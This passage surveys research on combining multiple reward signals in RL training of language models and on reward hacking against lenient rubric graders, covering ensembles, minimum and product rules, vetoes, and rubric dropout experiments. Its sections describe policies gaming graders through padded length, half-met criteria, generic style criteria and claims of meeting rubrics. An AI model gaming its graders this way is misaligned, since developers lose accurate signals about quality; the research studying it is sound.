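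Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. In place of human judgement, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, much larger than those in the ensembles. This model produced the preference labels, and in some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of them to imitate disagreement among annotators. They first tested best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses and leaves the policy unchanged. With noisy labels, the responses chosen by mean score began to get worse as n grew. Those chosen by the minimum or the penalised mean did not get worse, even at 12,500 responses per prompt.

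In training with Proximal Policy Optimization, the two conservative rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably limited the policy's improvement. With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. The policy trained on the mean was apparently moving towards responses that some of the models overrated.

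The results were less encouraging in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which used preferences from human annotators. The researchers pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Ensembles helped most when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n sampling of summaries of Reddit posts, the summary chosen by the mean score of such an ensemble was better than the original policy's in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and an average of 85.3% for individual reward models. Taking the minimum score worked slightly better than the mean for the smaller reward models on this task, but they found it worse than the alternatives overall.

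Eisenstein and colleagues also point out a technical problem with taking the minimum. Preference data compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to every response to that prompt leaves a reward model's predictions unchanged. If one model's scores for a prompt are 10 points lower than the others', the minimum is just that model's score. They therefore trained the models to keep the two scores in each comparison centred on zero. Taking the minimum over different criteria also requires comparable scales, because otherwise a grader that rarely gives more than 0.5 would determine most of the rewards.

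Comparable scales don't help if all the reward models make the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement could not have prevented them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can move the policy far from the preference data, to responses that every reward model misjudges in the same way.

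An ensemble of several full reward models takes a lot of memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes, so later work has mostly tried to reduce both. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) takes the minimum over several small scoring layers that share one large model. Sharing this much may make the ensemble less diverse. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that differed only in their final layer protected less well against hacking than ensembles with small adapters inside the model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a single reward model to give low scores to the responses that a policy selects for their high reward, while still fitting the preference data.

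These results apply only partly to multi-criteria training. In an ensemble, one low score next to four high ones suggests a scoring error, but when the scores belong to different criteria, the low one may reflect a real weakness. Taking the minimum then prevents a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another, but it doesn't check whether any of the scores are correct. It also gives no reward for partial progress, and in the experiments of Li and colleagues, policies trained on the minimum learned to guess.

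### The probability of meeting every criterion

A softer rule rewards a response according to how likely it is to be good on every criterion. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive it from the way reward models learn from comparisons. The difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer the first response, through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If a reference response with the score r* counts as good enough, then σ(r − r*) is the probability that a response with the score r beats it. The combined reward adds the logarithms of these probabilities:

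u = log σ(r₁ − r₁*) + … + log σ(rₖ − rₖ*)

A sum of logarithms equals the logarithm of the product. So u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every criterion, provided that the judgements on different criteria are independent given the prompt and response.

In their example, response A beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two criteria, while response B beats it with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Measured relative to the reference, each response's raw scores add up to 4.39, so the sum ranks them equally. The probability of being good on both criteria is 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B. With a drift penalty of weight 1, the best policy under the new reward raises the odds of A against B by a factor of 1.8, whereas the raw sum leaves them unchanged.

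The logarithm also reduces the benefit of raising a score that is already high. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. With the raw reward, training would multiply the odds of the better response by about 10, even though people would hardly notice the difference. With the transformed reward, it multiplies those odds by 1.01. Training therefore gains less from pushing a reward model's score into a range where the score is unreliable.

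Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They counted a response as a success if it exceeded the original policy's median response on both. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weightings of the raw scores, both with best-of-n sampling and after training. They attribute the gain at small distances from the original policy, where little hacking occurs, mainly to the transformed sum's emphasis on meeting both criteria. The gap widened as the policy moved further away and the raw sum led to hacking.

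The success rates may understate hacking because they come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the two smaller ones. In the ensemble experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, an evaluator of this kind showed less hacking than a language model that had never seen the data. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did use such an independent judge for single qualities, and the transformed reward also won in that test.

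The rule depends on the choice of reference. For harmlessness, a stock refusal is an obvious reference. For helpfulness, the researchers sampled 64 answers per prompt and used a high percentile of their scores. When they applied the logarithm with a reference of zero for every prompt, results were worse than with raw scores. If the reference is too low, the reward saturates while the answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect.

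These experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization. GRPO could undo some of the saturation because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 and are otherwise equal, this division turns the tiny difference in u into advantages of −1 and +1. As with small fixed weights, saturation protects the other criteria only in groups where those criteria also vary.

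### Thresholds for individual scores

A reward model may be a good guide up to a certain score and a bad one beyond it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, therefore stop rewarding a score once its average reaches a threshold. In its general form, the reward is

r = r₀ + μ₁(r₁ − θ₁) + … + μₖ(rₖ − θₖ)

where r₀ is the main objective, such as staying close to the original model, and θᵢ is the threshold for criterion i. As in the Lagrangian constraint that Li and colleagues tested, the multiplier μᵢ is a weight that shrinks once the average score passes the threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues report that this keeps each reward model in the range where it is useful and improves the final evaluation.

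The difficulty is finding the thresholds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how its researchers did so for a single reward model:

1. Train policies to maximise the reward model's score without any drift penalty.
2. Score their responses with a stronger reward model that stands in for the true quality.
3. Note the score at which further gains stop improving the quality.
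4. Repeat the procedure and keep the most conservative value.

The developer therefore has to let the policy hack the reward several times before the real training starts. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a search method that finds the thresholds within a single run. But Wang, Nagpal and colleagues observe that finding a threshold requires measuring true quality. A developer who could do that easily might train on true quality directly.

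A threshold suits a learned grader whose scores become less reliable as they rise. It is less suited to a format check run by a program, which stays equally reliable throughout training. For an easy criterion, the cap may also take effect too late, as happened when both of Li and colleagues' models collapsed before the weight on brevity fell to zero.

A threshold for an average also guarantees little about single responses. An average accuracy of 0.6 could mean that every answer is 60% right, or that the policy solves the easy problems and fails the rest. The minimum and the product avoid this ambiguity because they apply to each response separately.

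Some rewards with a similar name use fixed weights. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a constrained problem but keeps the multipliers fixed throughout training. The result, as the paper acknowledges, is a weighted sum with penalties. A high score on one criterion can therefore still offset a low score on another, as in any other weighted sum.

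### Vetoes in rubrics

Some criteria are so important that other points should not offset a failure to meet them. Gunjal and colleagues told the models that wrote their rubrics that missing an "Essential" item invalidates a response. But under the weighted sum, the response only loses that item's points. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response that misses the safe dose loses 5 of 22 points and can still earn the other 17.

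A veto enforces the intended priority by setting the whole reward to zero if the response commits a specified fault. *CARE* (2026) writes it as

R_veto = R × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

where R is the ordinary rubric reward and each s is 1 if the response avoids a particular fault and 0 if it doesn't. CARE adds these checks during training to block forms of hacking. In the bicarbonate case, a veto on giving the entire requirement at once would reduce the reward for the dangerous answer from 0.36 to 0. The one-line answer with the safe dose would keep its 0.23.

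But a veto applies only to the faults it lists. An answer that explains the formula and the reasons for caution but never recommends a dose doesn't trigger it, and could still earn 17 of 22 points, a reward of 0.77. If avoiding the question is the surest way to avoid a veto, training will favour evasive answers. To prevent this, the developer has to require a dose as well, which turns the veto into a gate.

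*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes conjunctive grouping, a less severe alternative. It combines related criteria into one item that counts only if the response meets them all, then takes the weighted average over the items. The choice of groups matters because some groupings would still give a dangerous answer the higher reward. If the formula and the safe dose formed one item, the dangerous answer would drop to 0.14, but the one-line safe answer would drop to zero.

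Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, combine vetoes with saturation, which makes additional points on a criterion count for less as its score rises. A failure on a critical criterion cancels the credit for the others, and a policy gains little from perfecting a single strength. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) later found that Huang and colleagues' model did better than the model it started from on several tests of open-ended writing, but worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test how well a model follows precise instructions. The comparison didn't include a version trained without the vetoes or saturation, so it can't show whether they caused these differences.

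Strict rules also make mistakes in the rubric more harmful. When scores are added, one wrong criterion of average weight in a ten-item rubric lowers a good answer's reward by a tenth, but if that criterion is a veto, the answer loses its whole reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces this risk before training by checking that the reference answer satisfies every essential item. If the reference answer fails an item, the language model that wrote the rubric has to treat that item as wrong or superfluous. The procedure also merges rubrics from several models and keeps only the items that most of them include. These checks catch criteria that are wrong for the reference answer, but they can't show whether a criterion would reject a different good answer.

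### Rules in developers' own reports

OpenAI used a product of two scores in the safety training of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the reward for a response as

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but also earns little, because its helpfulness is low. The policy can do better by answering the harmless part of a request or by suggesting a safe alternative, which the helpfulness grader counts as well.

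The product is less strict about borderline cases. A very helpful answer with a minor violation (h = 1, s = 0.5) scores 0.5, while a fully safe but less helpful one (h = 0.4, s = 1) scores 0.4. Helpfulness can still make up for some loss of safety, to a degree that depends on how heavily the safety grader penalizes small violations. A veto would remove this trade-off but would also treat a minor violation the same as a dangerous one.

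The researchers trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse unsafe requests and one with the new method, and had people compare the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's content policy, so their ratings are a check on the graders used in training. The share of clearly unsafe answers fell by a third.

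This is good evidence for the approach as a whole, but weak evidence for multiplying h and s in particular. The two models differed in their example answers and in what their rewards measured, and the main experiments included no model trained on the sum of h and s. The sum might have worked too, since it also gives partial credit to a safe alternative. The paper contrasts its reward with earlier work that mixed the two signals or treated safety as a constraint. It also mentions that Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for responses that are both compliant and more helpful, but gives no explicit formula for combining the two.

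Some developers apply the minimum to scores of 0 or 1, for which the minimum and the product are identical. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) uses

r = min(r_format, r_length, r_diversity)

so a response earns 1 only if it has the right format, an acceptable length and enough novelty. A policy that already meets most of these conditions will often succeed, which makes the lack of partial credit less of a problem than in hard mathematics. However, none of the three scores directly measures how well the model plays its character. The rule keeps the policy from neglecting one condition in favour of another, but it does nothing for a quality outside the list.

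*V-Rubrics* (2026) combines several rules to train a model that answers questions about images. The reward is a weighted average of a final-answer score and a rubric score, and a confirmed mistake of a listed kind cancels both. The grader sees the response and the criterion but not the image, so it can enforce this veto only as well as the written criterion describes the image.

### When a grader is wrong

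All these rules take the scores at face value. Suppose the grader in the first example overrates Y's accuracy as 0.7 instead of 0.2:

| Response | Sum | Minimum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.081 | 1.5 |
| Y, overrated | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Z | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 1.8 |

Every rule now ranks Y first. The mistake raises Y's reward by 0.5 under the sum, which is less than a quarter, but multiplies it by 3.5 under the product and by 13.5 under the gate. A rule that lets accuracy decide the reward also lets errors in the accuracy score decide it. The minimum does somewhat better, since Z keeps a positive advantage of 0.39, while its advantage becomes negative under the other rules.

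In the translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, stricter rules would have given the English paraphrase, which was in the wrong language, a higher reward than the Japanese translation, just as the sum did. The lower of the two scores was 0.57 for the paraphrase and 0.40 for the translation, and the products of the scores were 0.56 and 0.28. Both texts' accuracy scores would have passed a gate at 0.5. The language penalty that worked in the Chinese version of the experiment resembles a veto. It worked because the researchers knew about the fault and a program could detect it.

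The table compares the rules on the assumption that the graders are mostly reliable. The ensemble row covers several graders scoring the same quality, while the other rows cover scores for different criteria.

| Rule | What it stops | What it lets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Any compensation for the lowest score | Responses that a grader overrates on their weakest criterion | Sparse reward, with no credit for progress on other criteria |
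| Minimum or penalised mean over an ensemble | Errors made by only some of the reward models | Errors that all of them share | Several reward models to train and run |
| Log-sigmoid sum | Most compensation for a very low score, and large gains from scores that are already high | Moderate trade-offs between criteria | A suitable reference score for every prompt and criterion |
| Product | Reward for a response that scores zero on any criterion | Trade-offs between scores above zero | Weak incentive to improve one criterion while another is low |
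| Threshold for each average score | Further reward for a score past its useful range | Neglect of a hard criterion before the threshold takes effect | Measurements of true quality to set the threshold |
| Veto | Faults that the developer has listed and the grader detects | Unlisted faults and evasive answers | Zero reward for good answers if the check is wrong |
| Saturation | Large gains from perfecting one criterion | Neglect of a hard criterion while easy ones are still improving | A weaker incentive for excellent work |
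| Gate | Secondary credit for responses that fail the primary criterion | Wrong answers that the primary grader accepts | Little guidance on secondary criteria until the policy meets the primary one |

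## Medical and science rubrics marked by a weak grader

Response Y and its overrated accuracy score are fictional, but lenient grading is common in real training. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a grader gives credit by mistake, and whether these mistakes become more frequent as the policy learns. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), which contains roughly 110,000 questions with machine-generated rubrics. Its medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria. The reward was the normalised weighted sum.

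### A weak grader and a strong one

In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate open-weight model that costs much more to run, with everything else kept the same. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a panel of reference graders, following the same grading instructions as the training graders.

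Mahmoud and colleagues first compared the two training graders with the panel's majority vote on responses from the untrained policy. The table gives shares of all verdicts.

| Domain | Grader | Agrees with panel | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
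| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, notes that rubric graders err mostly by accepting criteria they should reject. Even a modest error rate can affect a large part of the reward. For instance, if the panel accepts 30% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini accepts 33.5%, and about 31% of those acceptances are wrong. Under the same assumption, 44% of its acceptances in science are wrong.

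To follow these errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They call a criterion newly credited if the training grader accepts it now but rejected it at the previous check. The exploitation rate is then

(total weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (total weight of all newly credited criteria).

Suppose three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 are newly credited. The three panel models all reject the first, disagree about the second and all accept the third. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The disputed criterion counts as correct, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds.

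With GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Using larger policies did not reduce exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader on Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored the larger models higher.

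The exploitation rate can rise without the policy getting better at fooling the grader. Once the policy has made most of the real improvements available to it, grading mistakes make up more of the new credit even if they occur at a constant pace. But a shortage of real gains doesn't fully explain the rise under the weak grader. The number of wrongly credited criteria also grew, and the medical policy trained with the strong grader had a flat exploitation rate even though it too stopped improving on HealthBench after step 350.

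HealthBench provides a separate check because its rubrics come from physicians and GPT-4.1 scored the responses, rather than the training graders or the panel. Each evaluation used the same 1,000 conversations. The table compares these scores with the panel's reward for the medical policy trained with the weak grader. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Training step | Panel reward, weak grader | HealthBench, weak grader | HealthBench, strong grader |
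|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Under the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then declined over the second half of training, while the training reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss is 19% when calculated from the scores they list. The final policy still scored well above the untrained model on HealthBench, although judges without a rubric rate the trained models much less favourably.

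### Three kinds of grading error

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave new credit and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training grader had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three kinds of error.

One of the medical criteria requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented responses below show how a grader could make each kind of error on this criterion.

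| Kind of error | Response that a lenient grader accepts | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of a compound criterion | Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. | 36.0% |
| The grader treats implied content as stated | Haemoglobin levels fall in pregnancy even though the body makes more red cells. | 34.6% |
| The grader accepts a related topic or concept | Blood volume increases during pregnancy. | 29.4% |

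The first response leaves out the dilution. The second implies the required claim but never states it. The third is on topic but doesn't compare plasma with red cells.

The most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting a response that met only one of two required conditions. The grading instructions already required the models to reject a response if any part of a criterion was missing. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might therefore work better than repeating the instruction, since a program could then check that the response meets both. In another 16.6% of cases, the response made a claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification, such as a recommendation that doesn't explain why it is necessary.

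The mix of errors barely changed during training and was nearly the same in both domains. It was also similar for both graders, even though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of rubric grading rather than blind spots of a particular model. But the similarity could also come from the rubrics, since all four runs used the same kind of machine-written criteria. If many of these have two parts, any careless grader will often miss one. The sorting method may also hide changes, because GPT-5.4 had to describe only the logical structure of each error, not its subject matter. A new trick could therefore end up in an old category.

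Still, the stable mix suggests that the policy did not need a special trick. Medical responses grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak grader, compared with 2.8 times under the strong one. A longer response touches on more of the topics in a rubric, and a lenient grader gives credit for many of these mentions. The weighted sum could not prevent this because it adds the points for a wrongly accepted criterion like any others.

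GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many ways, so these runs don't isolate the effect of a single fault. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known faults to a grader in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubric scores from a larger Qwen model and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

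Training on HealthBench prompts raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus for self-praise, but lowered it to 36.1 with one. A bonus this large is a cruder fault than ordinary leniency, but the comparison shows that a single fault can make training lower a score it would otherwise raise.

The policy also found some faults much sooner than others. On instruction-following prompts, it began to exploit the bonus for certain words at step 116 and the bonus for self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, good responses were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain the rewarded words but less likely to contain self-praise, so training on the task itself made the words more common. This would also explain why new credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments contained many errors from the first check. Half-met criteria are common in reasonably good answers,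 so the policy produces them without searching for them.

### A reference score that peaks and falls

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues tracked the same failure on questions from outside the training data. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, again with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the medical models on HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts, and the science models on ResearchQA, which has research questions from many fields. None of the test criteria appeared in the training rubrics for the same prompts.

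GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both marked every test response, with Sonnet as the reference grader. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, so a developer might use it for occasional checks but not for every training response.

For the 8B medical model, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. The science model peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600.

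Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either grader cannot explain this. If Sonnet were stricter by a constant amount, its scores would be lower throughout but would still rise with GPT-4o-mini's. They acknowledge that the same curves could come from a bias that changes with the policy's style. For example, Sonnet might give lower scores to the longer or more heavily formatted answers that appear late in training. They therefore also examined individual criteria and the responses.

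Over-crediting is the share of all criteria that the training grader accepts and the reference grader rejects. Unlike the exploitation rate, it includes credit that the policy already had before training. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the positive criteria for the 8B medical model's responses, while Sonnet accepted 48.7%. Over-crediting was 41.5%, so Sonnet rejected almost half of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted. The opposite error, where GPT-4o-mini rejected a criterion that Sonnet accepted, affected only 2.5% of criteria.

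GPT-4o-mini probably over-credited answers most on criteria about context and comparisons, which require more than mentioning the right topic. It marked nearly 90% of all criteria as met in both domains. In medicine, Sonnet marked only 31.3% of the criteria on whether an answer takes account of the context as met, compared with 50.2% of the clinical criteria overall. In science, it did so for 41.9% of the criteria that ask for a comparison and 59.5% of those that ask for an example.

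Yang and colleagues trace much of the problem to generic criteria that recur across prompts, such as "uses clear language" or "well-organized". A policy that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary may gain credit for good organisation on every prompt, whereas a criterion about a particular disease can reward a shortcut only on questions about that disease.

One machine-written science rubric, for example, has 16 criteria for a question about the probability that a die shows neither an odd number nor a multiple of 5. One criterion requires the final answer of 1/2, and four concern style or layout, with requirements such as at least four numbered sections with headings and a calculation typeset in LaTeX.

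The late responses fit this explanation. Without dropout, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science response reached the length limit. Some of the science model's decline may therefore come from unfinished answers rather than a lenient grader. Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics without the generic criteria, so the contribution of those criteria remains an inference.

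Near-perfect training scores may have made the problem worse. Between steps 400 and 600, the 8B medical model averaged 98% of the possible training reward. When almost every response meets almost every criterion, GRPO gives the few small differences that remain as much weight as large ones, whether they reflect quality or chance. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports similarly high scores for another rubric-trained model, which received full marks for all eight responses on 41.2% of prompts. That model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the grader could still give them high scores.

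### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout to make such shortcuts less dependable. For each prompt and training step, it works as follows:

1. Leave out a random fraction f of the rubric's criteria, but keep at least three.
2. Score every response in the group on the criteria that remain.
3. Divide each response's points by the total weight of those criteria and compute the GRPO advantages as usual.

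All responses in a group must be scored on the same criteria, or the advantages would partly reflect which response had the easier rubric. The grader still marks the full rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra grading. Tests always use every criterion.

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies a response's expected advantage by 1 − f. This applies equally to all responses, so on average it doesn't favour any of them. The difference lies in the variance that dropout adds:

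f(1 − f)(w₁²d₁² + … + wₖ²dₖ²)

Here w is a criterion's weight and d is the difference between the response's score on it and the group's average score. The formula assumes that each criterion has an independent chance f of being left out.

Suppose one response leads its group by 5 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an expected lead of 2.5, but the first response loses its whole lead half the time and the second only 1 time in 32. The standard deviations of their leads are 2.5 and 1.1, respectively. The first response's advantage is therefore a less steady training signal, which should slow the learning of shortcuts that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

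The same example suggests why dropout can't remove a shortcut. If the responses in a group differ only on the exploited criterion, dropping that criterion makes all advantages zero. When the criterion stays in, GRPO scales the difference back up to its full size. The policy therefore gets an update of the same size towards the shortcut, but half as often.

The table gives the reference grader's scores in percent. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

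| Test | Model | Peak without dropout | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

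Dropout improved results in every comparison but one of the 12, the 1.7B medical model with 50% dropout, which showed no gain. The largest gain was 7 points, for the 8B science model. Among the medical criteria, context criteria had improved the most for the 8B model at step 600. Sonnet's acceptance rate for them rose from 31.3% to 44.0% under 50% dropout. Training rewards stayed within about 1.5 points of those without dropout.

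But the reference score still declined in every setting. With 50% dropout, the 8B science model fell 16.4 points from its peak, about three quarters of the fall without dropout. Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two passes through the training data, and the models with dropout stayed ahead throughout.

Dropout also did little to raise the peak score. The 8B medical model peaked at 31.5% with 50% dropout and 31.2% without it. A developer who regularly checks the model with a reference grader could get nearly the same result without dropout by stopping near step 240. Dropout is more useful when such checks are too expensive or too infrequent to find the peak.

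Most of the medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4B medical model with 50% dropout. The first run, shown in the table, averaged 26.2%, and the second averaged 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The difference between these two runs was larger than the largest medical gain. On the 8B medical model, leaving out 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the criteria raised the score by between 0.4 and 2.0 points, with no steady trend, and leaving out 60% lowered it by 0.5. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the 8B science model are more convincing.

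These rubrics are long enough to cover many aspects of an answer even after half their criteria are dropped. Li and colleagues used only two or three rewards in their experiments, which left much less room to drop any, and rubric dropout mostly failed there.

### Dropping similar criteria together

Rubrics often repeat the same requirement in several criteria. One medical question in the training data is about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria reward stating that the injury becomes rare in older children, and one of those three requires a separate section for it. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. On saved science responses, independently dropping half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward, because the remaining criteria rewarded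 many of the same responses.

Block dropout leaves out similar criteria together. A language model converts each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning. The method links criteria whose vectors are close and treats each connected set as a block, unless the set is too large. In the example, the chance of removing the whole requirement rises from one in eight to one in two. The grouping is approximate. In the rubric for the die question, it put the list of possible outcomes in the same block as the correct use of terms.

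At the same 50% fraction, block dropout scored higher than independent dropout for all three model sizes. For the 8B, 4B and 1.7B models, the reported gains were 0.8, 2.8 and 1.9 points on HealthBench-Hard and 1.5, 1.8 and 2.2 points on ResearchQA. Block dropout scored higher even in the 1.7B medical setting, where independent dropout had brought no gain. The 2.8-point gain is the least certain, because it comes from the second of two pairs of runs, and in the first pair block dropout scored lower than independent dropout (25.1% against 26.2%). Averaged over both pairs, the gain is less than a point.

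### Giving more weight to criteria that vary

Yang and colleagues compared dropout with POW3R, a method that Tyagi, Guo and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (2026). Tyagi and colleagues found that about half of all criteria don't help an untrained policy learn, because either every response in a group meets them or none does. POW3R multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5. The factor is higher for criteria whose verdicts differ more between responses. POW3R also keeps the balance between categories such as accuracy and completeness.

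POW3R matters mainly for criteria that some responses meet and others fail. Among these, it favours criteria that about half the responses meet over those that nearly all meet or nearly all fail.

POW3R outperformed the ordinary weighted sum in experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, who trained and tested on separate parts of HealthBench and averaged three runs. Qwen3-8B scored 31.5% with POW3R, 29.9% with the ordinary weighted sum and 27.8% before training. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 32.7%, 29.6% and 28.0%.

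In Yang and colleagues' 8B medical experiment, however, POW3R averaged 27.0% late in training, compared with 28.2% without intervention. Over-crediting was slightly higher, at 42.2% compared with 40.4%. The best score during training was almost the same with and without POW3R, so the method made the later decline worse without slowing early learning. Yang and colleagues suggest that the criteria with the most varied verdicts may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. When only some responses in a group use a new shortcut, the grader's verdicts on the affected criterion differ, and POW3R gives that criterion more weight.

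The two results don't necessarily conflict. Tyagi and colleagues used a newer grader, GPT-5.4-nano, and tested on the same kind of rubric they trained on. They acknowledge that any consistent bias in the grader carries over into the weights, which is likely to matter more with GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues also left out two parts of POW3R. They didn't balance categories, because their rubrics had none, and they recomputed the factors from each group instead of smoothing them over time. Their result rests on one run and a difference of 1.2 points, so it is a reason to test POW3R with weak graders but not strong evidence against it.

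Other methods use disagreement between graders as a warning. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), where the rubric grader is again GPT-4o-mini, a second model assesses each response without the rubric, and training relies less on the rubric score when the two assessments diverge. The score from an independent judge rose from 0.271 with ordinary GRPO to 0.317, while over-crediting fell only from 24.6% to 22.0%. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, combine several graders, give more weight to confident verdicts and exclude responses on which the graders strongly disagree. Their method did better than any single grader, but a plain average of the graders' scores did not. Like reward model ensembles, neither method can detect a mistake that all the graders share.

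### How far to trust the reference graders

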